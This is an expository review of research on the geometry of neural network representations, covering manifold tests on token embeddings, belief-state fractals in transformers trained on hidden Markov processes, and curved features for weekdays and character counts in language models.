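*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes a related effect, in which stretching a manifold hides some of its dimensions. If 500 points are scattered over a strip 10,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbouring points are typically about 10 units apart, so their positions across the strip barely affect the distances, and the estimate is close to 1. If a layer then compresses the length by a factor of 10,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to 2, because the strip's existing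 second dimension is now large enough relative to the first to measure.

A fall in the estimated dimension is just as ambiguous, because a layer that stretched the square back into a strip would lower the estimate from 2 to 1 without losing any information. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* reports that the dimension fell steadily with depth in networks trained on artificial hierarchical data, and interprets this as a gradual simplification of the problem. But the estimates alone cannot show whether the networks discarded variables or only shrank them relative to others. To find out, an experimenter would have to try to recover each variable from the networks' activity.

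For claim B, the layer profiles are evidence that training changes how variation is distributed among directions, but they do not give a reliable count of the variables in the activity.

### Testing token embeddings

A dimension estimator produces a number whether or not the data lies on a manifold. Fefferman and colleagues' procedure can reject the manifold hypothesis, but it isn't usable in practice because they did not give the values of some important constants. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) developed a practical test in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* and applied it to the token embeddings of four language models. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that the first stage of the model looks up for that token in a learned table.

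The test counts how many tokens lie within a radius r of a chosen token. On a d-dimensional manifold, this count grows as rᵈ, so plotting its logarithm against log r gives a straight line with slope d. Around the token "#" in GPT2, for instance, the slope is about 53.

If the data only lies near a manifold, the slope can change. Consider points scattered through a sheet of paper. At radii smaller than the paper's thickness, doubling the radius multiplies the count by eight, as in any solid. At much larger radii, it multiplies the count by only four, as on a surface. Robinson and colleagues allow for this with a more general structure, a fibre bundle, in which each point of a low-dimensional base has further dimensions attached to it. For a fibre bundle, the slope may decrease as the radius grows, but it may not increase. They test three hypotheses at every token:

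- the tokens nearby lie on a manifold, so the slope does not change;
- they lie on a fibre bundle, so the slope does not increase at small radii;
- they lie on a fibre bundle, so the slope does not increase at larger radii.

Robinson and colleagues reject a hypothesis at the 0.001 significance level. They chose open models of moderate size because the test needs the embedding of every token.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected, small radii | Fibre bundle rejected, larger radii | Median dimension, small radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
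|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

Most of these tokens fail only the strict manifold test. Their slope decreases as the radius grows, but noise or thickness could explain this, so they may still lie near a manifold. Few tokens violate the fibre-bundle hypothesis: at most 19 in GPT2, three in Mistral7B, one in Llemma7B and none in Pythia6.9B.

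Some of the rejections could also be due to chance. If every token satisfied the manifold hypothesis, a test at the 0.001 level would reject it for about 50 tokens each in GPT2 and Pythia6.9B and 32 each in the other two models. The observed counts are not much higher. Robinson and colleagues state that the smallest p-values they report account for multiple testing. Chance would produce almost no rejections if they also applied the 0.001 threshold to corrected values, but many of the rejections could be false alarms if they applied it to uncorrected ones. Even without correction, the smallest p-value for the manifold test in each model is 3 × 10⁻⁷ or less, which would be unlikely in tens of thousands of tests if the hypothesis were true for every token.

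A genuine rejection can also have more than one cause. The test assumes a minimum reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. A manifold that bends more sharply than this minimum allows could still fit the data. Uneven density could also lead to a rejection, because the straight-line rule is exact only for very small radii. At larger radii, a tight cluster of tokens on an ordinary surface could change the slope.

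Robinson and colleagues also argue that the embeddings cannot form a single manifold because the dimension varies so much between tokens. In GPT2, the dimension at small radii is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. Noise and sparse data probably exaggerate this variation. Llemma7B's median dimension of 4,096 equals the number of coordinates in each embedding, and 32,016 tokens are far too few to establish a dimension that high. An estimate that high means only that a token's neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance.

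The irregular tokens share some linguistic features. In GPT2, they are tokens that can only begin a word, and in Pythia6.9B nearly all are fragments with little meaning of their own. Several of those that violate the fibre-bundle hypothesis, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role. Llemma7B and Mistral7B have identical vocabularies but different irregularities, so training must influence where they occur.

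None of this directly tests claim B, which is about a network's activity. The table has one fixed entry for "monitor", but in later layers the activity at that token can depend on whether the sentence is about a computer screen or about keeping watch. An irregularity in the table may therefore not appear in that activity, which also may not form a manifold even if the table is perfectly regular.

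### Whether irregularities reach the output

Robinson and colleagues give conditions under which irregularities in the table would persist to the model's output. Suppose the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account, holds w tokens. Each embedding has ℓ coordinates, and a manifold of dimension d contains all the embeddings. Someone records m tokens of output, where

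m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w.

They prove that a generic transformer then embeds the space of input sequences in its output. This embedding keeps distinct inputs distinct and preserves the shape of the space, including its irregular points. The first condition is equivalent to mℓ > 2wd, so the recorded output must have more than twice as many coordinates as the input sequences have dimensions. The embedding theorem for reservoirs has a similar requirement.

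For Mistral7B, w and ℓ are both 4,096. With d = 48, the median at small radii, 97 output tokens are enough. Pythia6.9B also meets the conditions, but GPT2 would need 1,038 output tokens and its window holds only 1,024. Llemma7B fails by a wider margin. With the lower dimensions measured at larger radii, all four models meet the conditions. But a median is not really the right number, because a manifold containing all the tokens must have at least the dimension of the highest-dimensional neighbourhood.

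"Generic" means that the result holds for all but exceptional transformers, and training might produce an exceptional one. The theorem also covers every possible sequence of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish, and meaningful text might avoid many of the irregularities. An embedding also doesn't guarantee that the irregularities have a large effect. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable responses, but they leave experiments to future work.

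*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* raises a more basic problem for any claim about manifolds in language models. A vocabulary is finite, so its embeddings are a set of isolated points, which has dimension zero. The activity in later layers also has dimension zero, because a finite vocabulary allows only countably many finite texts. A language model's activity can therefore lie near a low-dimensional manifold but cannot cover one. Any claim about manifolds in these models has to specify a tolerance, as Fefferman and colleagues do with ε, and a range of distances at which to measure the dimension.

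### Pieces of different dimension

A set can have few dimensions everywhere without being a manifold. For example, a wire soldered to a metal sheet has one dimension along the wire and two on the sheet. Mathematicians call manifolds of different dimensions joined together a stratified space. Photographs of a cat whose tail is sometimes hidden also form a stratified space.

A stratified space, such as a wire joined to a sheet, can produce the increase in slope that a fibre bundle rules out. Around a point on the wire one unit from the sheet, the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the radius until the radius reaches 1. Beyond that, the ball includes part of the sheet and the number grows faster. The few increases that Robinson and colleagues found are compatible with such a structure, but their test can't identify which kind of irregularity caused them.

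Ordinary networks can turn a manifold into a stratified space, because many contain units that output zero when their input is negative. Suppose two of these units receive the coordinates x and y of points in a disc with radius 1 and centre (−0.5, 0). Where x and y are both positive, the outputs equal the inputs, so the activity is two-dimensional and reaches a height of 0.87. Where x is negative and y is positive, the first output is zero, so this part of the disc collapses onto a vertical line that reaches a height of 1. The top of the line extends above the two-dimensional region, and the activity there is one-dimensional. Points where both coordinates are negative collapse to (0, 0).

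The input in this example is a manifold and the units need no training, but the activity is not a manifold. The activity still has at most two dimensions everywhere, so a weaker version of claim B holds, in which the activity is low-dimensional but its dimension can vary from place to place.

Researchers could look for stratified structure in a language model's activity by adapting Robinson and colleagues' test. They would record the activity at the last token of many passages and count the neighbours of each recorded state at increasing radii. Gride is convenient for this because it compares the first neighbour with the second, the second with the fourth and so on, which measures the slope at increasingly large distances. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* used six such comparisons, up to the 32nd and 64th neighbours, but combined the results across passages.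 Separate results for each passage would show whether the dimension varies from place to place.

Such a test would need to control for uneven density. One option is to train a network on animations of the digital cat and vary how often the tail is hidden. This changes the density of the data, but not the number of dimensions it has when the tail is visible or when it is hidden. If the measured dimension changed at the moment the tail disappeared, no matter how often the tail was hidden, density would be an unlikely explanation.

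## Networks trained to predict: do they recover the hidden variables?

Researchers can test which variables a network's activity encodes by generating the training data from hidden variables they choose, then looking for those variables in the trained network. Dimension estimates cannot show this. Researchers can also change the training goal while keeping the data the same, to test whether training a network to follow or predict its input affects which variables it encodes.

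### Predicting the next observation or copying the present one

*Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations* (Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) begins with a card game. Each place on a five-by-five grid has its own random hand of five cards, so neighbouring places look no more alike than distant ones. A small feedforward network receives the hand at the current place and a move (north, south, east, west or stay), and has to predict the hand at the next place. When the researchers plotted the network's hidden activity along the first two principal components, the points formed a grid, even though the network could have solved the task by memorising all 125 combinations of place and move.

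The network's equations help explain why. For place s and move a, the hidden activity is

x = tanh(w_s + w_a + b),

where w_s and w_a are learned vectors for the place and the move, and b is a constant. Let s′ be the place just north of s. Going north from s and staying at s′ both lead to the hand at s′. If the network produces the same activity in both cases, then

w_s′ − w_s = w_north − w_stay.

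The right-hand side is the same for every starting place, so each step north shifts the place vector by the same amount. The same holds for steps east, so the 25 place vectors form a regular grid. This is a small example of the equivariance in step 2 of the tracking argument, because a movement in the world corresponds to a fixed transformation of the representation.

A network could predict correctly without this arrangement, because its output layer could map two different patterns of activity to the same hand. But the patterns nearly coincided in all of Recanatesi and colleagues' simulations, so the symmetry depends on how networks learn as well as on the task.

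In their main experiment, Recanatesi and colleagues simulated an agent wandering around a square arena of 64 by 64 locations with randomly coloured walls. The three hidden variables are the agent's two position coordinates and its direction. At each step, five sensors measure the distance and colour of the wall ahead, producing 20 numbers. A recurrent network receives these numbers and the agent's latest move. They trained 50 networks of 100 units to predict the next observation and another 50 to reproduce the current one.

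The measure of how well a network had recovered the agent's position was the correlation between the two position coordinates and the network's first three principal components. Over training, the predicting networks moved most of the information about position into these components, while the networks that reproduced their input did not. In a larger predicting network of 500 units, individual units also became active in particular parts of the arena, which did not happen in a network that reproduced its input.

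The larger network's linear dimension rose during training, but its intrinsic dimension did not. Recanatesi and colleagues measured linear dimension with the participation ratio, which equals k when k directions share the variance equally. By the end of training, the linear dimension was about 3.5 times the intrinsic dimension, as expected for a strongly curved manifold.

Intrinsic dimension was also lower in the predicting networks than in the reproducing ones, even though the same three variables generate the observations in both cases. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that the reproducing networks' activity was less smooth, which can raise the estimate without adding any variables.

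The comparison has two further limitations. A network can reproduce its input without using memory or the agent's moves, so the two training goals differ in more than timing. The advantage of prediction is clearest in linear measures, which could miss information about position that a network trained to reproduce its input encodes nonlinearly.

The result is awkward for the tracking argument because the networks trained to reproduce their input were the ones that met Ruffini and colleagues' tracking condition, a match with the present input. The experiment therefore supports a version of the argument based on prediction better than the version Ruffini and colleagues state. Recanatesi and colleagues offer a similar explanation in terms of groups: a predicting network has to work out how a move transforms an observation, which a reproducing network never has to do.

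The effect also occurs outside navigation. In a simulation of an arm, a network was trained to predict the future positions of the elbow and wrist from their current positions and the signals to six muscles. Its activity came to encode the two joint angles, which it never received as input. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) examines how the outcome depends on how far ahead a network must predict, its depth and the course of its training.

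### Recovering a map from a stream of views

Gornet and Thomson trained a network to predict what an agent would see as it moved through a virtual environment. Gornet (2027) reports in *Predictive Coding for Cognitive Mapping* that the network's activity reflected how close places were in space, not how similar they looked, and that the network could distinguish places that looked identical.

Time provides the necessary clue to distance, because views that are close in time come from places that are close in space. An agent that moves at most one step at a time, for example, is at most ten steps away after ten moves. Views from the same place can still be far apart in time, as when an agent walks a long loop back to where it started.

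Gornet turns this idea into a theorem about graphs, in which places are points, possible moves are links and each place has a label for the view from it. Suppose two graphs produce the same set of label sequences along paths of length N. The theorem concludes that they have the same structure if both meet three conditions:

- the paths cover every place and every link;
- the first label identifies the starting place, and each later label identifies which neighbour the agent moved to;
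- no two places have the same set of possible future sequences.

If the agent can start anywhere and retrace its steps, the second condition requires every place to have a different view. Restricting the starting place allows views to repeat, but the three conditions then no longer determine the graph's structure. For example, a single one-way walk with the views A, B, C, A could go once around a triangle or along a row of four places whose two ends look alike, and both graphs meet all three conditions. A longer walk could distinguish them, because only the triangle allows the sequence to continue. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption about which paths the agent can take and for how long.

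The theorem also leaves open whether training will find a model that reproduces the sequences. Even a perfect model can recover only distinctions that affect the views. Gornet's example is a flat grid on which the views repeat every w steps to the east. The simplest model that predicts them is a cylinder, because places w steps apart in that direction produce the same future sequences.

If the views also repeated to the north, the simplest model would be a torus. Grid cells in the mammalian brain are similar, since each one fires at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around. If a group of these cells shares a spacing and orientation, its joint activity depends only on where the animal is within one repeating tile. Opposite edges of the tile correspond to the same activity, so the activity lies on a torus even though the floor is flat and doesn't repeat.

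A network can track position without a torus. Two units can follow an animal's position exactly by adding each movement to a running total, a process called path integration, and their activity forms a flat sheet. If a trained network developed periodic cells, something besides the task must have contributed, such as the form of output the designer chose or a limit on the units' activity. Recanatesi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain grid cells.

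### Belief states

In the arena, a network can infer the agent's position fairly accurately from what it has seen. But many processes never reveal their hidden state, so the best a predictor can do is assign a probability to each possible state. This distribution is the belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers trained to predict the next letter of a sequence.

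The sequences came from hidden Markov processes, in which a hidden state changes at random over time and each step produces a letter. One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, labeled a, b and c. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The resulting state produces its own letter (A, B or C) with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

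Before seeing anything, an ideal observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first letter is A, the probabilities of a, b and c become (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the observer updates them in three stages:

1. *Allow for a possible change of state.* The probability of a becomes 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.773. The other two become 0.114 each.
2. *Multiply by how likely each state is to produce a B.* This gives 0.773 × 0.075 = 0.058 for a, 0.114 × 0.85 = 0.097 for b and 0.114 × 0.075 = 0.009 for c.
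3. *Divide by the total, 0.163.* The new belief state is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

If the letters had been B and B, the belief state would have been (0.013, 0.975, 0.013). Both sequences end in B, but the best predictions differ, so a good predictor has to retain information about earlier letters.

### Why the belief states can form a fractal

Three probabilities that add up to 1 have two independent coordinates, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Each letter moves every point in the triangle towards one corner, producing a smaller, distorted copy of the triangle. All belief states that follow an A therefore lie in the copy near corner a.

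These copies leave a hole in the middle. Even if the observer was certain of b, seeing an A raises the probability of a to 0.37. After any letter, at least one state has a probability of 0.37 or more, so no belief state can lie close to the centre, where all three would be about 1/3. Each further letter shrinks the whole picture again, including the hole, so smaller holes appear inside each copy, then still smaller ones inside those.

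The resulting set is a fractal with holes at ever smaller scales, so it isn't a manifold, even though it comes from combining three smooth transformations, one for each letter. Step 1 of the tracking argument also builds a complicated set by combining a few transformations, but here each letter makes the belief state jump instead of moving it through a sequence of small steps. A few simple rules can therefore generate all of a network's input without confining its activity to a manifold.

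### Finding the fractal with a linear map

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers on sequences from Mess3. In a transformer, the residual stream is a running vector to which each layer adds its results. Here it had 64 numbers at each position. For every possible sequence of up to ten letters, the researchers calculated the correct belief state b and recorded the final residual stream a. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and the constant vector c that made

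b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. W turns 64 numbers into three, and plotting the results reproduced the fractal closely. The match developed gradually during training. With only ten letters the network can show just the coarser levels of the fractal, since the finest holes appear only after longer sequences.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because its belief state and its next-letter probabilities determine each other. A network that represented only its next prediction would contain the same information. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, RRXOR, which produces two random bits followed by a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. For an observer who knows where the sequence is in this cycle, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer needs to remember the first bit to predict the third.

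RRXOR has 36 distinct belief states, many with identical next-letter probabilities. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95) but not those between the next-letter probabilities (R² = 0.31), so the network was keeping information for later predictions. However, a regression recovered the belief states well only when it combined the residual stream from all four layers.

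A network can predict perfectly without representing belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that does this for RRXOR. As in the card game, training appears to favour a simple arrangement that the task does not require.

The earlier limit on the dimension of a contracting network's activity does not cover random processes like these, because it relies on the driving system's present state determining its past, and here many different histories can lead to the same hidden state. Mess3 has only three hidden states, which form a set of dimension zero, but its belief states spread across a two-dimensional triangle.

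### How attention changes the shape

An ideal observer updates its belief one letter at a time, but a transformer's attention combines information from all the earlier letters at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer trained on Mess3 handles this mismatch.

They found that attention approximately adds a separate correction for each letter, with older letters counting less. For the version of Mess3 described above, their equation multiplies each correction by 0.85 per step. For the sequence A, B, the calculation starts at 1/3 for each state. Rounded to two decimals, the recent B adds (−0.26, 0.52, −0.26) and the older A adds (0.44, −0.22, −0.22). The total is (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which can't be a set of probabilities because one number is negative. The correct belief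 state is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

In the transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues trained, the activity just after the attention step formed a fractal that differed from the fractal of correct belief states. The feedforward block that follows, which processes each position separately, then reshaped it into the correct one. The shape of a network's activity therefore depends on the structure of the data, the network's architecture, and where in the network the activity is measured.

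### Separate beliefs about separate parts

Belief states can require a huge number of dimensions when a process has many parts. Suppose two independent processes each have three hidden states. A joint belief assigns probabilities to all nine combinations, which takes eight independent numbers. But if the beliefs about the two processes are independent, two numbers for each are enough, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the joint ones. The possible joint beliefs then form a curved four-dimensional surface inside an eight-dimensional space. Storing the two beliefs separately reduces the linear dimension from eight to four and leaves the intrinsic dimension at four.

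Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers represent processes that run in parallel separately or jointly. They ran five processes and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the input showed that there were five parts. A joint belief about all five would need 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs would need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the residual stream, down from about 100 before training. The directions that encoded different processes also became nearly perpendicular.

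The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few to represent the full joint belief. But networks with up to 480 dimensions also represented the processes separately, so lack of space does not explain the result.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes separate beliefs less accurate, because a token that fits expectations about one process is more likely to be genuine, and so is better evidence about the others. At every noise level, the networks first settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, they later expanded into additional dimensions and improved their predictions. With 20% of the tokens randomised, the networks stayed close to the separate representation. Small simple recurrent networks gave similar results, but larger ones spread the variance over more dimensions.

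This supports the suggestion that a preference for simplicity could explain some of what tracking cannot. The preference can also reduce accuracy, at least temporarily, so it is not a consequence of good prediction.

### When hiding part of the world adds dimensions

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extend these experiments to processes that influence each other. They describe each process as an agent whose outputs become another agent's inputs. They prove that any pair of data streams can be described this way, so the description is useful only when the agents are simple.

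An observer that sees both agents' outputs can keep separate beliefs about each agent. In one experiment, eight dimensions were enough to represent these beliefs. Hiding one agent's outputs raised the number to about 22, because the observer then has to infer what the hidden agent did. Each guess affects its beliefs about both agents, so it can no longer treat them separately.

The trained transformers followed the same pattern, though less exactly. Capturing 95% of the variance took an average of 16 dimensions in transformers that saw both agents and 27 in those that saw only one. In all ten paired comparisons, the number was higher when one agent was hidden.

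This is an important complication for the tracking argument. In Ruffini and colleagues' account, the activity of a network that tracks its input should be simpler when the input has fewer degrees of freedom. Here the network has to represent more to predict an input that contains less, because it must also represent uncertainty about what is hidden. The cat's hidden tail could have the same effect, since a network predicting where the tail will reappear must keep track of all the places it might be.

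### Does the network use what a probe finds?

All these studies rely on probes, which are maps that researchers fit from a network's activity to the variable they are looking for. A flexible enough probe could produce the expected picture from unrelated activity. Shai and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by randomly reassigning the belief states to different sequences. This preserved the fractal but broke its connection to the input, and the fitted map then sent every point to the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the map on 20% of the data, and it still worked on the other 80%.

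These checks show that the activity contains information about the belief states, but they don't show that training put it there. Ehrlich and colleagues obtained an R² of at least 0.83 for both agents in one of their transformers before training, and at least 0.998 after. The belief state depends largely on recent input, which random networks can preserve, so probe scores need an untrained control, as dimension estimates do.

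These checks also do not show that the network uses the information. To test this, Ehrlich and colleagues changed the belief about one agent and measured the effect on the output. They fitted a linear map E from the belief state for that agent to the final residual stream. To replace belief b with belief b′ from another sequence, they added E(b′ − b) to the residual stream. If the network uses the belief, its predictions should change to those of an ideal observer who holds b′ about that agent and the original belief about the other. In their main experiment, this intervention closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and these target predictions.

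Fitting a map from beliefs to activity worked better for changing the network's predictions than fitting one from activity to beliefs and reversing it. Maps from activity to beliefs sometimes relied on directions in the activity that varied with the belief but had little influence on the output, so reversing them was unreliable. Even with the better map, the researchers could not steer the predictions effectively for every process they tried.

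The experiment changed the residual stream after the last layer, so it shows that the output depends on the represented beliefs, but not that the network uses them to calculate later beliefs. RRXOR would allow a stricter test. After the network has read the first of the two random bits, an experimenter could replace the belief that it was 0 with the belief that it was 1, in every layer at that position. If later calculations use the stored belief, the prediction for the second bit should stay at 50–50, while the prediction for the third should reverse.

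## Curved features inside language models

In the belief-state experiments, the researchers generated the training data from hidden variables they had chosen. Ordinary text has hidden variables that nobody chose, but some are easy to name, such as the day of the week or how far along a line a word falls. A language model could store such a quantity along a single direction, by adding a vector in that direction whose length depends on the value. The original linear representation hypothesis is that networks store every concept this way.

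A single direction suits temperature better than it suits a cycle such as the days of the week. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days are at opposite ends, although they are adjacent in time. A circle, which takes two dimensions, places each day between the days before and after it. Language models also use curves for quantities that have an order but no cycle, although a straight line might seem sufficient for those.

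### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. Their definition excludes pairs of quantities that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, and pairs that never occur together, such as two dog breeds. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates constrain each other at every point.

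Engels and colleagues searched with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a pattern of activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. No single entry can describe a circle, so the dictionary tends to contain many entries that point to different places around it. The researchers grouped entries with similar directions, reconstructed the activity from one group at a time and inspected the results. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months, and "winter" fell between December and January on the month circle.

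Engels and colleagues looked at about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B, and those two circles were the only clear examples they found. They do not know whether such features are uncommon or whether their method misses them, for instance because most have more than two dimensions.

Researchers tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although its activity contains both circles, so the circles alone are not enough for the arithmetic.

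The researchers then changed the starting day inside the two larger models. They fitted a linear map from the activity at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle, and moved that point to the position for another day, for example Thursday. They also replaced the activity outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions, so that no other copy of the original day could influence the answer. If the model reads the day from the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this intervention shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activity at that word. When they moved the point inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

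These results show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but they don't show how the models calculate the answer. The models may rotate the starting day's point around the circle, so that adding two days turns it by two sevenths of a full circle. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B's later layers. After they subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of days could explain separately, the remaining activity arranged the answers in a circle.

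*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives evidence against rotation in a related model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% when the count went past December. Rotation would make "four months after November" no harder than "four months after January". The paper concludes that the model adds ordinary base-10 numbers, so that November plus four becomes 15, which it must then convert to March. Both sets of results could be correct, because a model could use the circle to look up that November is month 11 and do the addition elsewhere. Moving the point on the circle would then still change the answer.

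### Counting the characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced curved features through a whole calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Many documents that language models learn from, such as court rulings and archived emails, have lines of limited width. Predicting the line breaks in these documents requires counting characters, but the model receives each token as a whole number that does not show how many characters the token contains.

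One of their prompts limits lines to 50 characters and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the prompt gives atomic number 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model therefore has to work out the current character count, the line width and the length of a word it has not yet produced. When the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at different widths, the model predicted the line breaks reliably by the third line.

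The model's average early-layer activity at each character count from 1 to 150 traced a single twisting curve, and six axes captured 95% of the variance in these 150 averages. The curve therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one and a linear dimension of about six. A linear probe also predicted the count accurately (R² = 0.985), so someone who relied on the probe alone might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

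A sparse dictionary represents the same curve in pieces. Ten of its entries each respond to a limited range of counts, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these entries to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

### Why the counting curve bends

The curve is a compromise between telling nearby counts apart and using few dimensions. On a straight line with the counts one unit apart, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activity to a standard length, which squeezes any straight line into at most half a circle. Neighbouring counts then end up so close together that noise can easily hide the difference. Giving each count its own axis separates them well but takes 150 dimensions, and makes 42 no more similar to 43 than to 150.

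A simple calculation illustrates the cases between these extremes, with every count given an arrow of length 1. The curve in the middle row goes once around one circle, twice around a second and three times around a third, with the three circles perpendicular to each other.

| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Half a circle | 2 | 0.02 |
| Curve around three circles | 6 | 0.09 |
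| One axis per count | 150 | 1.41 |

With six dimensions, neighbours are more than four times as far apart as on the half circle. (This toy curve closes up, so 150 lies next to 1, which isn't true of a real line of text.)

The compromise has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. On the toy curve, the cosine similarity of two counts falls from 1 to −0.44 as the gap between them grows to 31, rises to about zero at a gap of 50, and falls again to −0.33 at 75. The similarities in the real model also fall and rebound. Gurnee and colleagues show that this happens when vectors that resemble only their near neighbours are compressed into a few dimensions as accurately as possible.

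### How attention compares two curves

The model stores the line width along a second curve, at the tokens that mark new lines. To detect whether the current line is nearly full, it has to compare a point on this curve with a point on the first. An attention head can do this because it computes the inner product of a vector from the current token with a vector from each earlier token, and draws most of its information from the tokens with the highest inner products.

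In the model's ordinary activity, the directions for counts and line widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other until each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. With an offset of 5, for example, the score for a line width of 50 would be highest at a count of 45. As a result, the head attends to the previous line break when the end of the line is near.

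This comparison would fail if each quantity lay along a single direction, because the score would be proportional to the product of the two numbers. With a width of 50, the product is 2,250 for a count of 45 and 2,500 for a count of 50. The score would keep rising with the count, so no peak would mark the approaching limit.

Sliding the counting curve along itself with a fixed linear map is a form of equivariance, since adding a fixed number of characters to the line corresponds to a fixed transformation of the representation. Gurnee and colleagues prove that curves made of sine and cosine waves can be slid this way and note that most winding curves cannot. Such waves describe the model's counting curve well, explaining at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. But the equivariance can only be approximate, because the model represents high counts less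 finely than low ones.

A single boundary head can't precisely track how many characters remain in a line. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and the heads' outputs add up to a curve on which every value from 0 to 40 has a distinct position. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

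### Interfering with the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these curves. Removing the directions that encode the count made the model much worse at predicting line breaks and had little effect on its other predictions. In the "aluminum" prompt, replacing the average activity for 42 characters with the average for other counts changed whether the model started a new line, even when they changed only the six dimensions that contain the curve.

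They also used their account of the mechanism to predict a mistake. In files that record code changes, the characters "@@" mark a place where a new count might begin. Inserting them into the prompt drew the counting heads' attention away from the real line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols and delimiters.

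The study leaves parts of the calculation unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It also shows that such curves are hard to find. Gurnee and colleagues first trained probes and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model did not store separately. They found the curves only after using the sparse dictionary to identify which quantities to measure.

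The character count appears in neither the input nor the output, and the model keeps it because the next token depends on it. The result therefore favours the prediction-based version of the tracking argument, as do Recanatesi and colleagues' experiments.

### Distance in meaning and distance along a curve

There are two theories of where these curves come from. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between each pair. The distance between two years is the number of years separating them, and the distance between two dates is the shorter way around the calendar. If each value has its own representation, and the representation changes continuously with the value, then the representations of a cycle, such as the dates in a calendar, form a closed loop, and those of an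 interval, such as a range of years, form an open curve.

To get from the general shape to actual lengths, they assume that the cosine similarity of two nearby values depends only on the distance d between them, through some smooth function g(d²). For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. When d is small, the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance is about

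√(−2g′(0)) · d.

The factor in front of d is the same everywhere on the curve, so the small steps along any path on it add up to a length proportional to the distance the path covers in meaning.

This also explains why the curves wind. If the representations lie on a sphere of radius 1 and neighbouring years have a cosine similarity of 0.98, neighbours are 0.2 apart, and the 99 steps from 1900 to 1999 make a curve about 20 units long. No two points on the sphere are more than 2 apart, so the curve has to bend repeatedly to fit. Winding may also be useful, because it lets a linear map extract more complicated functions of the year than the year itself.

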